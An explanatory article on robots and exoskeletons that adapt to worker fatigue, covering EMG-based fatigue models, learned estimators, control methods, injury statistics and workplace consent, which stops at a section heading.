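# Robots and exoskeletons that adapt to worker fatigue, and the problem of consent

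## What are fatigue-adaptive robots and exoskeletons, and why build them?

A fatigue-adaptive machine is a robot or powered exoskeleton that estimates how tired its user is and adjusts its help to match. The user shares a tool or load with the robot, or wears the exoskeleton. Engineers build these machines mainly to reduce the strain on workers' muscles in heavy or repetitive jobs, and most are still laboratory prototypes.

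*Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* (Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues, 2018), for example, describes a robot arm that helps a person cut through a beam of wood with a two-person saw. At first the person leads. The arm goes slack while the person pulls, then stiffens and draws the saw back, and its software learns the motion over repeated strokes. Electrodes on the person's shoulder measure the activity of two muscles, and a program uses the readings to keep a fatigue score for each. When either score reaches 30% of its maximum, the arm stops following and drives the stroke itself. The person still steadies the other end of the saw and chooses where to cut, but the shoulder can partly rest. Four men tried the system, and their average shoulder-muscle activity fell from about 19% to 6% of maximum after the arm took over.

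### Sensing, estimating, adapting

The arm in this experiment is a collaborative robot, or cobot, designed to share a workspace, and sometimes a tool or load, with a person. It adapts to the person's fatigue through a three-step loop.

The machine first takes a measurement from the worker's body. The sawing arm uses surface electromyography (EMG), which records a muscle's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Other systems use heart rate or movement. Software then computes a fatigue estimate, a number representing how tired the worker is. Because people differ in strength and electrode placement varies slightly each time, the software scales each EMG reading against the person's maximum voluntary contraction (MVC), the strongest contraction that person can make on request. When the fatigue estimate reaches a trigger level, the arm changes its behaviour. Its help lowers the muscle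 activity that the electrodes record, which affects the next estimate, and the estimate begins to fall as the person rests.

Some systems act before fatigue sets in. In *Estimating Human Muscular Fatigue* (2026), Zahedi and colleagues had people make reaching movements with a robot, estimated their effort from EMG, and adjusted the robot's damping (its resistance to being moved) so that muscle fatigue did not set in. The group that ran the sawing experiment later proposed monitoring and managing fatigue in selected muscles (Peternel, Fang and colleagues, 2019, *A selective muscle fatigue management approach to ergonomic human-robot co-manipulation*).

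The same loop can run in an exoskeleton, a worn device that supports part of the body, if it has a motor. Passive exoskeletons use springs and dampers. Some let the wearer change the spring tension, but the device cannot do this by itself. Active exoskeletons use battery-powered motors, so a controller can vary the support from moment to moment.

An active exoskeleton does not necessarily adapt to fatigue, though. In *Wearable Technologies* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the typical example of an active suit that may vary its support with the speed of a lift or bend. Such a suit could respond to every movement in a shift without estimating whether the wearer was tired.

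### Muscular, mental and perceived fatigue

"Tired" can describe several conditions, and the sawing arm's sensors provide direct information about only one of them. Muscular fatigue is a decline in a muscle's ability to produce force after sustained or repeated effort. Mental fatigue is a decline in alertness and concentration after long periods of demanding thought or attention. Perceived fatigue is how tired the person says they are, usually on a rating scale.

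All of these may rise together over a hard shift, but they have different causes. Muscular fatigue is local, so a shoulder can be close to failing while the legs are fresh. *Estimating Human Muscular Fatigue* explains that a muscle that repeatedly shortens and lengthens tires more slowly than one under static load, because it briefly relaxes and gets better blood flow. A worker holding a panel overhead may therefore tire sooner than one who moves a similar load up and down.

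A rating of perceived fatigue reflects much more than the state of one muscle. A bad night's sleep, boredom, or the thought of four more hours on the line can raise it. Mental fatigue can build with almost no muscular effort, as it might in someone who checks parts for defects all day. The sawing arm relieves the person of pulling but not of supervising, so it leaves any mental load from the job unchanged.

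Measurement can also blur the categories. To set up their model, Peternel and colleagues (2018) asked each participant to hold a fixed level of muscle activity for as long as possible, until the task became uncomfortable. They used the endurance time to calculate how quickly that person's fatigue estimate should rise, so an estimate that is supposed to describe muscle also depends on the participant's sense of discomfort. Someone who stopped early out of caution would get a lower endurance value, and the arm would later take over sooner.

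### The safety motive

The main argument for building these machines is the harm caused by musculoskeletal injuries, which affect muscles, nerves, tendons, joints, cartilage and spinal discs. The National Safety Council's *Musculoskeletal Injuries* reports 937,620 cases in US private industry over 2023 and 2024 that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer. The wider category of overexertion, repetitive motion and bodily conditions was the largest cause of such cases in those years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). The median case in this category involved 24 days of absence or altered work, compared with 14 days for all causes.

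Musculoskeletal injuries are especially common in warehouses. The National Safety Council's *Warehousing & Storage Spotlight* shows at least 70 musculoskeletal cases with days away from work per 10,000 full-time warehousing workers in every year from 2011 to 2020. The manufacturing rate was 30.6 per 10,000 in 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number, incidence rate, and median days away from work*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the warehouse rate in 2021 and 2022 was almost five times that of private industry as a whole, and warns that employers and workers may under-report these injuries. In a separate review of warehouses and delivery companies, GAO found that the most common hazard was overexertion and bodily reaction.

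More recent figures cover all kinds of injuries and illnesses. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 2025 rates of 4.4 cases per 100 full-time workers in transportation and warehousing, 2.5 in manufacturing and 2.3 across private industry. The safety argument is therefore much stronger for warehouses than for factories in general, although some factory jobs, such as overhead assembly, can be very hard on the body.

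Most of the cost figures come from insurance data. GAO cites a cost to employers of at least $17.7 billion in 2021, an estimate by the insurer Liberty Mutual whose method GAO did not evaluate. Liberty Mutual's release *25th Annual Index Helps Employers Improve Safety to Better Protect Employees* (2025), which uses 2022 data, lists overexertion from handling objects as the costliest cause of serious injury, at $13.7 billion out of $58.78 billion for all workplace injuries. These two figures are not independent, since both come from Liberty Mutual. *NSC Marks Five Years of Combating Ergonomic Injuries* (2026), a trade report in Occupational Health & Safety, gives a more recent figure of $19 billion a year for musculoskeletal disorders. Liberty Mutual ranks causes by medical and lost-wage payments, which leave out pain and what a worker can no longer do at home.

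Fatigue-adaptive devices are meant to prevent injuries by reducing muscle strain and therefore fatigue. Fatigue appeals to designers as a measure because it appears within minutes, whereas an injury that leads to a compensation claim may take five to ten years to develop, as one expert told GAO. But fatigue is only a proxy for injury risk. A single forceful lift from a bent position can injure a fully rested worker, and a fatigue estimate would not predict it. GAO found that exoskeletons generally reduce muscle strain in laboratories, but there is only limited evidence so far that they reduce injuries at work.

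Fatigue may also endanger people by dulling their attention. According to *Construction exoskeletons may help workers spot hazards by reducing fatigue* (2026), a university news report from Texas A&M Stories, workers felt less fatigue and recognised more hazards while using a lower-back exoskeleton. The photograph with the report shows a passive device, so the finding supports reducing fatigue in general but does not show whether machines that adapt to it would help.

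### The hierarchy of controls

Safety professionals have a standard way of deciding what to try first. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US federal research agency, ranks protective measures from most to least effective in what it calls the hierarchy of controls:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for instance by automating a lift so that nobody has to do it.
2. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as an automated tool in place of a manual one.
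3. Engineering controls redesign the work to separate people from the hazard, for instance with a barrier.
4. Administrative controls change how long, how often or how intensely people face the hazard, as job rotation does.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as safety glasses, protects a worker who still faces the hazard and who has to use the equipment correctly every time.

Occupational health professionals told GAO that they generally class wearables in one of the bottom two levels. In a warehouse where people bend all day to pick up boxes, a lift table that raises the boxes may do more good than a back-support exoskeleton, because it removes some of the bending. Exoskeletons make more sense in car assembly, where workers often have to raise their arms to work on the underside of a vehicle and a company cannot easily redesign the job to avoid that posture.

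Cobots are harder to place on the list. An arm that does the pulling automates part of a strenuous task, which belongs near the top. But the sawing arm takes over only after the person has done enough work to reach the trigger level. This delay is useful at first, because the arm learns the stroke by following the person. Once it has learned, it would spare the shoulder more if it pulled from the first stroke. An employer considering a fatigue-adaptive machine should probably ask whether the worker needs to get tired at all.

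### What is in use

American workplaces mostly use the simpler devices. The companies that GAO visited or interviewed used mostly passive exoskeletons, mainly for the arms and back. GAO chose its interviewees for their experience, so their answers do not represent US industry as a whole, but a trade publication's list from October 2024 also contained more passive models (64) than active ones (25). Active suits tend to be heavier and more expensive. Some of GAO's interviewees thought active suits might be more common abroad, and one manufacturer had sold mainly in Europe before it turned to the United States.

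Reports from 2026 show active devices being used for heavier and more unusual work. Chu's *Exoskeletons deployed under extreme working conditions; market set to expand* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, describes power-line workers who wore 2.5-kilogram exoskeletons about 370 metres above the Yangtze. Chips in the suit track step frequency and stride length and adjust the leg support in real time. This adapts the suit to the wearer's movement, which does not require an estimate of fatigue. The onboard sensing also does not establish that anyone else receives the readings.

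Sellers' claims should be considered separately. MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) describes a fabric suit with electrically activated artificial muscles that the South Korean company SARTEXO is bringing to market. The developer reports that the suit cuts lower-back muscle activity by more than 40%. Karl Zelik, a co-founder of the exosuit maker HeroWear, writes in Occupational Health & Safety's *Exoskeletons Are Reshaping Warehouse Safety* (2026) that interest in workplace exoskeletons has surged, and cites a 2025 survey by the logistics company DHL. He may well be right about interest, but his claim is weaker evidence about use and has no bearing on whether the devices adapt to fatigue.

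Employers can already collect data from workers' bodies without an exoskeleton. Ergonomic sensors are small motion trackers worn on the back, hip or arm. They provide no physical help, but they record posture throughout a shift, and a safety specialist can analyse the results. One company told GAO that it was unclear whether such data belonged to the company or to the device's manufacturer.

### The parties, and why consent is an issue

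At least four parties have a stake in a fatigue-adaptive machine. The worker supplies the readings and lives with the injury if the machine fails to prevent one. The employer chooses the equipment and wants both output and fewer injuries. The manufacturer needs sales, sets or recommends the trigger level, and may hold the data. The insurer pays claims, so it has reason to care which workers and jobs are likely to produce them.

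Workers' and employers' interests overlap when the machine only takes some of the weight, but less so once the fatigue estimate has other uses. Peternel and colleagues (2018) suggested, for example, that a company could take a worker off the production line when the estimate reaches a certain level. An exhausted worker with paid breaks might welcome this, but someone paid by the piece could earn less.

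Consent is an issue because a worker who depends on the job may accept the sensors out of fear of what would happen if they refused. Even a willing worker may have agreed only to getting help with a heavy load, not to every later use of the data recorded about their body.

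## How does a machine estimate fatigue from the body?

A fatigue-adaptive machine has to estimate muscular fatigue from what it can record while the job goes on, because no sensor measures fatigue directly. The direct test would be to stop the worker every few minutes and measure how far the force of a maximum contraction had dropped, but this would be tiring in itself and would hold up the line. Some methods detect changes in the body's signals that usually accompany fatigue. Others add up how hard a muscle has worked and calculate the fatigue that should result.

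### What EMG shows

A muscle contracts when nerve signals set off electrical pulses along its fibres. Electrodes on the skin pick up the sum of many of these pulses, and this signal changes in two ways as the muscle tires. Its amplitude, or size, rises because tired fibres produce less force and the nervous system brings in more fibres to hold the same load. The pulses also travel more slowly along tired fibres, which stretches them out in time and shifts the signal towards lower frequencies. Researchers usually track this shift through the median frequency, the point that splits the signal's power in half.

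When someone holds a drill overhead without moving, the rise in the muscle signal's amplitude and the fall in its frequency tend to be easy to see. Amplitude alone is ambiguous because it also rises when a person pushes harder. *FatigueFormer* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing remedy, which is to read the two trends together. If amplitude rises while frequency falls, fatigue is a better explanation than extra force.

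But the signal varies even when the arm is still. Zhang and colleagues had 30 adults bend an elbow against a fixed resistance at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their maximum voluntary contraction until they could no longer hold 90% of the target force. The researchers kept 31 features of each muscle's signal that changed reliably with fatigue, 15 rising and 16 falling. Some were useful at every force level, but the usefulness of others depended on how hard the person was pulling.

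Most tasks that engineers intend for these robots involve moving the worker's arm, which makes the frequency method unreliable. In sawing, the shoulder muscles go from strong effort to near rest within a single stroke, which changes the signal's frequency content whether or not the muscles are tired. It is also hard to choose how much of the signal to analyse at once, because a short stretch captures only part of a stroke and a long one mixes pulling with resting. *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* reports that the team that built the sawing arm tried median frequency first and found the results "unpredictable and inconsistent".

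EMG also has practical drawbacks. Sweat and poor electrode contact make the readings inaccurate over a long shift, and surface electrodes cannot reach deep muscles. The worker would also ideally repeat the maximum contraction every time someone reattaches the electrodes, which could mean every morning on a factory floor.

### Adding up the effort

Having given up on frequency, the sawing team wrote a model that keeps a running total of effort. They borrowed its shape from an electrical circuit in which a capacitor charges quickly at first and then more slowly as it fills. The software applies two equations to each muscle separately:

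- While the muscle is working (A ≥ 0.1): dV/dt = (1 − V) × A / C
- While the muscle is resting (A < 0.1): dV/dt = −V × R / C

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the fatigue estimate, which runs from 0 for a fresh muscle to 1 for an exhausted one, and dV/dt is how fast it changes per second.
- A is the muscle's activation, the current EMG reading as a fraction of MVC.
- C is the muscle's fatigue capacity, in seconds. The larger it is, the more effort the muscle can put in before V climbs.
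- R is the recovery rate. The team set it to 0.5 for everyone and called this a conservative choice.

The term (1 − V) makes the fatigue estimate, V, rise more slowly as it approaches its maximum. During rest, V falls more slowly as it gets lower.

C comes from the endurance test described earlier. The charging curve never quite reaches 1, so the team assumed that V stood at 0.993 when the person stopped, which is where such a curve stands after five of its time constants. Solving the first equation for C gives

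C = −(A × T) / ln(1 − 0.993) ≈ (A × T) / 4.96

where A is the activation that the person held and T is the endurance time. Each participant did the test at 20% and at 50% activation, and the team averaged the two values of C.

Suppose someone can hold 20% activation for 300 seconds. If we ignore the second test for simplicity, C is 0.2 × 300 / 4.96, or about 12 seconds. During a steady effort, the first equation gives V = 1 − e^(−At/C), so V reaches a trigger level of 0.3 after about 22 seconds. If the person then relaxes below 10% activation, V halves in about 17 seconds.

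Those 22 seconds are only 7% of the time that the person could have kept going. The percentage is the same for strong and weak people, because C scales both times equally. The team chose the low trigger of 0.3 to keep people strong during demanding work, but a manager who saw "30% fatigued" on a screen could easily think, wrongly, that the worker was 30% of the way to exhaustion. A trigger of 0.7, which the same group used in later experiments, corresponds to about 73 seconds, or 24% of endurance time.

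The rhythm of the work also matters. If the same person repeatedly pulls at 20% activation for one second and then relaxes for one second, the gains and losses nearly cancel out, and V levels off at about 0.29, below the trigger, however long the job lasts. At 30% activation with the same rhythm, V reaches the trigger.

The model's simplicity has other odd consequences. The model treats a muscle that works at 9% of its maximum all afternoon as resting, so its fatigue estimate falls to zero, although a low static load can tire a muscle over hours. C also appears in the recovery equation, so a person with twice the endurance takes twice as long to recover, although there is no obvious reason why a fitter muscle should recover more slowly.

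A more serious problem is the assumption that endurance falls in proportion to effort, so that pulling four times as hard exhausts a muscle in a quarter of the time. Recordings by Zhang and colleagues suggest that endurance falls faster than this. They divided the recordings into overlapping pieces, one starting every quarter of a second, and obtained 32,597 pieces at 20% of MVC but only 2,818 at 80%. If each of the 30 people made one attempt per level, the average hold lasted roughly 270 seconds at 20% and 23 seconds at 80%, a drop by a factor of almost twelve. Those were elbow muscles, and the people held a constant force instead of a constant EMG level, but if the shoulder has a similar curve, no single value of C could fit both light and heavy work. Averaging the values that fit each would make V rise too fast in light work and too slowly in heavy work.

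The team acknowledged that more detailed models might be more precise but defended theirs as easy to calibrate and run, which is a fair argument for a prototype. However, the software never checks whether the muscle has lost force. In the sawing trials, V rose while the men pulled and fell once they could relax, but the equations would have produced that pattern whether or not V was accurate.

### Learning the pattern from examples

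*Estimating Human Muscular Fatigue in Dynamic Collaborative Robotic Tasks with Learning-Based Models* (Kiki, Niaz and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns how features of the EMG signal change as a person tires. Ten university students moved the handle of a robot arm from side to side against a steady resistance, one cycle every ten seconds, while electrodes recorded the activity of two shoulder muscles. Each student did six trials, continuing each one until they could no longer go on, usually after about 24 cycles. The researchers built and tested their models on these recordings, and the robot did not adapt to the students' fatigue.

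The models estimated how far through the trial the person was. If someone lasted 24 cycles, the right answer at the twelfth was 50%. Three of the models used the signal's mean and median frequency, total power and amplitude. One of these was a linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, and the other two (random forest and XGBoost) combine many decision trees. The fourth model was a neural network that used a picture of the signal's frequencies over time. The researchers trained a separate set of models for each student, using five of the student's trials for training and the sixth for testing.

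The root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, was 20.8 points on the 0–100 scale for the neural network, 23.3 for the random forest, 24.8 for XGBoost and 26.9 for the linear regression. A program that always output 50%, without using the electrodes, would have an error of about 29 points, because the correct values run evenly from near 0 to 100 in every trial. The neural network is clearly better than that, and the linear regression only slightly. The researchers do not report a comparison with counting cycles, which might do well in a task with a fixed pace.

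The students also rated their fatigue from 0 to 10 after each cycle, and the ratings closely followed the fraction of cycles completed (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Kiki and colleagues take this as validation of their measure. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the instructions had everyone start at 0 and stop at 10. Any fairly steady rise in between would have produced a high correlation.

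The researchers built personal models because the students' signals differed so much. Some students relied more on the muscle at the side of the shoulder and others on the one at the back, and the strength of the link between EMG features and fatigue varied widely between people. Signals also varied between trials by the same student, though less. The researchers attribute most of the remaining error to movement, because a clean signal is harder to record then than during a steady hold. Workers have to tire themselves out several times before a personal model can estimate their fatigue.

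A factory would also want to know whether a model trained on one movement works for another. Kiki and colleagues tried this with one participant, using models trained only on the side-to-side task to estimate fatigue in up-and-down and circular movements. They trained the models first on six trials and then on 18. The errors, in points, were as follows:

| Model | Up and down, 6 trials | Up and down, 18 trials | Circular, 6 trials | Circular, 18 trials |
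|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 27.1 | 15.8 | 30.1 | 22.4 |
| Random forest | 20.3 | 20.6 | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| XGBoost | 20.4 | 22.1 | 28.3 | 25.1 |
| Linear regression | over 100 | over 100 | 47.8 | 27.2 |

The tree-based models remained fairly accurate, probably because the researchers gave them each feature's change since the first cycle instead of its absolute value. With six training trials, the neural network did slightly worse on circles than a constant answer of 50%. With 18 trials, it improved a great deal. These results are encouraging, but they come from one person making smooth, repetitive movements.

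The experiment also gave a reason to use EMG. The force people applied to the handle did not change noticeably as they tired, so a force sensor in the robot would have detected no change until they stopped.

### Simulating the muscles

A robot can nevertheless do something with force if it also knows the position of the arm. In 2019 Peternel and colleagues replaced the electrodes with a simulation of the muscles, in four steps:

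1. They recorded a person's arm in various positions while the hand pushed in various directions.
2. OpenSim, a program that models bones, joints and muscles, calculated how much force each muscle needed to produce. Several muscles pull on the same joint, so many combinations would give the same push, and the program chose the one with the smallest sum of squared activations.
3. This calculation was too slow to run during work. A statistical method known as Gaussian process regression learned to predict its results from arm position and hand force.
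4. During the task, a force sensor on the robot and a motion-capture system supplied those two inputs. The predicted muscle forces went into the same fatigue equations as before, with force in place of EMG activation.

Six men tested the method by drilling into an object that the robot held. The system needed no electrodes, although the researchers attached some as a check. It could estimate the load on muscles too deep for surface EMG, and it could predict endurance before any work began. For one polishing task that required a 40-newton push, it predicted that a person in the best position could last 28.6 seconds pushing upwards and 907 seconds pushing downwards, where gravity helps.

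The simulation relies on several assumptions. One is that people use their muscles economically, but they often tense opposing muscles to steady a tool. This tires the arm without adding to the push, so EMG detects the effort but a force sensor doesn't. The simulation also needed calibration for each person. The motion-capture system required markers on the body, though the group suggested that a cheaper camera could replace it.

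*A Human Digital Twin Approach for Fatigue-Aware Task Planning* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used wearable motion sensors instead of a camera, partly because objects in a workshop can block a camera's view. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular person or thing, kept up to date with live data. In this study, the twin was an upper-body skeleton that was scaled to the worker's measurements and followed the movements of nine sensors on the chest, shoulders, arms and hands. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate muscle forces, using OpenSim's results from ten volunteers who assembled desktop computers. They then used the network's estimates in the Peternel equations to decide which assembly steps to give to a robot.

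OpenSim took about 43 seconds to process one second of movement, and the network took 0.048 seconds. The network's force estimates differed from OpenSim's by an average of 1.131 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple. This measures how well the network imitates OpenSim, not how close either comes to the force in a real muscle. Because motion sensors cannot measure weight, the software assumed that a person was holding a part whenever a hand came within 2 centimetres of it, and added the part's weight to the calculation.

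You and colleagues also calculated C without the endurance test, using published curves of how long people can typically sustain a given effort at each joint. This would make the system much easier to introduce in a workplace, but it also means that a fit worker and an unfit one with the same build and movements would get the same fatigue estimate.

### Heart rate, skin conductance and movement

Heart rate is easier to measure than EMG because a wristband is enough. It rises with physical effort because working muscles need more oxygen, but heat or worry can also raise it. It also cannot show which muscles are tired. Heart-rate variability, the small variation in the time between beats, reflects the nervous system's control of the heart. Researchers in human–robot collaboration mostly use it to study mental workload and stress.

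The *Synchronized AMG and EMG Dataset of Lower-limb Muscle Activities in Everyday Training* (2026) used heart rate to help decide when to pause leg-muscle recording, but not to measure fatigue. The researchers paused when a wristband showed a high heart rate or the person reported fatigue or discomfort, and continued only once the heart rate had dropped and the person said they were ready. This seems about right for what the signal can support, and it left the decision to resume partly with the person.

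Skin conductance measures how easily a small current passes across the skin. Sweat raises it, and the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action controls the sweat glands, so skin conductance is a rough sign of arousal. A hot workshop also raises it by making people sweat. To account for this, Chen, Yang and Deng (2026), in *Online Multimodal Workload Assessment in Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, took a new 15-second resting baseline before every run, at the same temperature as the task.

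Fatigue also changes how people move. They slow down, bend a joint less far, or use other parts of the body to help. *Data-Driven Approach for Upper Limb Fatigue Estimation Based on Wearable Sensors* (Otálora, Segatto and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of this a few small sensors could detect. Thirty people did biceps curls, without a robot, until they could not continue. They wore EMG electrodes, motion sensors on the wrist and neck, and an elbow brace with an optical fibre that measured the joint's angle. They rated their exertion every 20 seconds, and the software learned to classify each curl as low, moderate or high fatigue.

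The system was right 96.2% of the time with all the sensors and 95.4% without EMG, so the electrodes added very little. This is a strong result for avoiding electrodes on workers, but the task was about as favourable as possible. Everyone started fresh and repeated one movement until exhausted. In a warehouse, a worker's elbow might bend less because the next box is on a higher shelf rather than because of fatigue.

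Accuracy can also drop sharply for people whose data was not used to train the software. For *ErgoAssist* (2026), a wearable system that gives feedback on posture, researchers used motion sensors to predict physical discomfort. The best model was right 79% of the time when its training data included the same people, while the best model for new people was right 65% of the time.

### Combining signals

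Since each signal has weaknesses, several groups have tried combining them. Most of this work estimates stress or workload instead of fatigue. Chen and colleagues combined skin conductance with three measures of how a person handles a robot-held marker: sideways corrections, the direction of the contact force and jerkiness. Twenty-four people traced a path on a corrugated board under various combinations of temperature, noise and light. The combined score had an average correlation of 0.308 with pupil size, which increases with mental effort. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The correlation was positive for 23 of the 24 people, so the connection is probably real but weak. A neural network given the same four measures did about as well, at 0.313.

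The method could not estimate fatigue without changes. Skin conductance tends to drift during a task, so Chen and colleagues gave it less weight as time went on. But fatigue might also appear as a slow rise, which their correction could remove. Each run lasted four minutes, and they calculated the scores afterwards, so no robot responded to them.

*MultiPhysio-HRC* (Bussolan, Baraldo and colleagues, 2025) collected a much wider range of signals: heart, skin, muscle, breathing and brain activity, along with voice and facial expressions. Fifty-five people did mental tests and virtual-reality games on the first day, and 42 of them returned to take apart e-bike batteries by hand and with a cobot. They repeated the battery task up to five times so that they would get tired. But the questionnaires covered anxiety, workload and emotion, not fatigue, so the dataset has no direct fatigue ratings for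 software to learn from.

The first results on this dataset were poor. Models classified a new person's stress and mental workload as low, medium or high, and their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. Random guessing among three equally common classes would score about 0.33. The researchers had even adjusted each person's data to that person's own minimum and maximum, which would not be available on a worker's first day. Bussolan and colleagues expect better models to improve on this, and they may well be right, since these were off-the-shelf methods. So far, the results offer little support for the idea that adding sensors is enough.

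### What the estimates are trained to match

Learned models have to be trained on correct answers, and in most of these studies those answers are people's own reports. Zhang and colleagues measured electrical activity in muscles but trained their software to predict ratings of exertion, as did Otálora and colleagues. Their software therefore uses a muscle signal to estimate perceived fatigue, which is different from the running total of muscular effort in the sawing arm, even if a screen would label both "fatigue".

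Some datasets also use one label for both mental and physical fatigue. *Enhancing Fatigue Detection through Heterogeneous Multi-Source Data Integration and Cross-Domain Modality Imputation* (2025) draws on three public datasets in which people answered yes or no when asked if they were fatigued. Only one separates mental from physical fatigue, and the researchers merged its two labels to match the others, so either kind counted as a yes. Software trained on this label could not distinguish a worker who needed a robot to take more of the weight from one who needed a break from concentrating.

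Mental and physical strain may change differently over time. Wang, Xiao and Mueller (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics*, asked people to rate their strain during repeated periods of work and rest in a simulated construction task with a robot. Cognitive strain rose at a steady rate during work and fell along a curve during rest. The fatigue estimate in the Peternel model, by contrast, rises fast and then levels off. Wang and colleagues chose ratings over sensors because the link between body signals and perceived effort can vary with the person, the task and the surroundings.

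Physical measurements can be only loosely related to how tired a person feels. *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (Molina-Sanchez, Missiroli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 32 people lifted boxes with and without a powered elbow exosuit, which assisted the lift but did not adapt to fatigue. In one task of 60 lifts, participants rated their fatigue from 0 to 100 after each lift. At the start, they felt about 5 points less tired with the suit than without it, but by the end the difference was only 1.6 points. EMG readings, available for 21 participants, showed no clear sign of a similar decline in the suit's help to the biceps. The suit also reduced perceived fatigue more in people who had first done the lifting without it.

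## What does the machine do when it judges that a worker is tired?

When the fatigue estimate reaches the trigger level, a cobot can take over the heavy part of the job, shift the load to fresher muscles, change its pace, or do some of the worker's tasks. An exoskeleton is worn on the body, so it can do little more than raise or lower its support. Most of the cobot evidence below comes from laboratory prototypes that adapt to the person, along with one trial on a production line. The exoskeleton evidence is less direct because the devices respond to movement or muscle activity, or stay at a preset level of support.

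### Damping and stiffness

A cobot's software controls how the arm feels to someone who pushes it. In admittance control, a sensor measures the force of the push, and the software calculates how fast the arm should move in response:

velocity = force / (ms + b)

Here m is a virtual mass and b is virtual damping, a resistance that grows with speed. Neither has to match the real arm. The symbol s stands for a rate of change, so the mass matters only while the arm is speeding up or slowing down. Under a steady push, the arm settles at a speed equal to the force divided by b.

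Suppose the mass m is 10 kilograms, the damping b is 50 newton-seconds per metre, and a worker pushes the arm with 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. The arm approaches 0.4 metres per second and gets almost two-thirds of the way there in 0.2 seconds. If the software lowers b to 25, the same push produces 0.8 metres per second, but the arm takes twice as long to get up to speed or coast to a stop. If the software raises b to 100, the arm reaches only 0.2 metres per second and stops soon after the worker lets go.

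Lowering the damping b helps a tired person with a long move, since halving b halves the force they need to keep the arm at a given speed. It also makes overshooting easier. For the last few centimetres of fitting a part, someone with an unsteady hand might prefer a higher b, even though they would have to push harder.

In impedance control, the robot measures how far it is from a target position and pushes towards it, as a spring and damper would. The stiffer the spring, the harder the robot pushes at a given distance. The sawing arm varies its stiffness between 75 and 1,500 newtons per metre, so when the saw is 10 centimetres from the target, the arm pushes with a force of between 7.5 and 150 newtons.

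A stiffer robot helps if its target is where the work needs to go, but it gets in the way if the person wants to go somewhere else. Some cobots therefore adjust their stiffness to what the person seems about to do. *Collaborative Robots Adapting Their Behavior Based on Workers’ Psychological States* (Morandini, Currò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 experiments, including one with a robot that helps someone fit a gear onto a shaft. The robot becomes softer when its measurements suggest that the person wants to move, and stiffer otherwise. It needs no estimate of fatigue to make this adjustment.

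### Taking over the heavy part

The sawing robot uses its electrode readings both to take turns with the man at pulling the saw and to estimate his fatigue. *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* describes how the software combines the activity of the two shoulder muscles into a moment-by-moment estimate of how stiff his arm is. The robot goes slack when this stiffness estimate is high and stiffens when it drops. It does this on every stroke, however tired he is.

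When the fatigue estimate reaches 30%, the robot stops learning, becomes stiffer, and plays back the stroke at the rhythm the man had set. He can still pause or resume the work. He can also choose where to cut, because the robot has no stiffness along the length of the beam and he can slide the saw to a new spot. The researchers set the trigger level in advance, so he doesn't choose when the robot takes over.

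The same four men also tried a polishing task. The robot carried the weight of the polishing machine from the start, while each man pressed it against a surface and moved it around. The robot learned how hard he pressed by averaging the force over five seconds. At the 30% trigger, it took over the pressing and left him to steer.

Average muscle activity fell from 17.2% to 4.6% of maximum in polishing, a drop of about 73%, and from 19.2% to 6.0% in sawing, a drop of 69%. Both fell below 10%, the level at which the fatigue equations switch from effort to recovery, so the fatigue estimate began to fall too.

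These reductions are large, but they mostly confirm that a person pulls less when a robot takes over the pulling. The researchers compared each man's activity before and after the takeover, but they did not compare the fatigue trigger with a robot that took over after a fixed time or as soon as it had learned the stroke. The experiments therefore show that the takeover relieves the shoulder, but not that estimating fatigue is a good way to time it.

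The robot also needs a rule for what to do once the person has rested. The researchers suggest that it could either carry on or hand back some of the work when the estimate reaches a lower threshold. If that threshold were 0.15 and the person were the example worker from the previous section, who can hold 20% activation for 300 seconds, the robot would lead for about 17 seconds, the worker would pull steadily for about 12 seconds, and then the robot would take over again. Some people might like the variety, but others might find it maddening to swap roles several times a minute.

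Another drawback of waiting for fatigue is that the robot learns from someone whose technique may be getting worse. A higher trigger level gives it more tired strokes to copy. The researchers suggest ending the learning earlier or giving more weight to strokes the person made while fresh.

### Shifting the load to fresher muscles

A robot can also relieve a tired muscle without taking over the work. In the 2019 experiments that replaced electrodes with a muscle simulation, Peternel and colleagues had the robot hold an object while a person polished or drilled it. The robot could move or turn the object so that the person used different muscles.

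For polishing, the software searched for the hand position in which the person could keep going longest. It predicted how long each muscle would last in each position and took the shortest of these times as the limit for the whole arm, since one exhausted muscle is enough to stop the work. It then chose the position with the longest limit. When the person had to press upwards with 40 newtons, some positions in the 20 by 40 centimetre search area gave less than half the endurance of the best one. The best position was in a corner of that area, so there may have been a better one outside it.

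According to the paper, this method also applies to someone working alone, without a robot. An employer could use the result to set the height of a workbench, which would help from the start of the shift without sensors on the worker.

The drilling method is for jobs that fix the position of the hand, such as work inside a car frame. The software tried every way of dividing six arm and shoulder muscles into two groups, favouring divisions in which the muscles of each group worked together and the two groups worked at different times. One group contained the biceps, the front of the shoulder and the main chest muscle. The other contained the triceps, the back of the shoulder and the large muscle at the side of the back.

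The person began by drilling forwards and upwards, which used the biceps group. In the results for one of the six men, the front of the shoulder was the first muscle to reach the 70% trigger. The robot then turned the object so that he had to drill forwards and downwards, which shifted the work to the triceps group.

The person still supplies all the drilling force. Alternating between muscle groups may delay failure in any one of them, but the whole body keeps working, and the fatigue estimate covers only the muscles in the model. The robot responds to fatigue by changing the angle of the object, even when the worker wants to put the drill down.

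### Sharing the force by posture and fatigue

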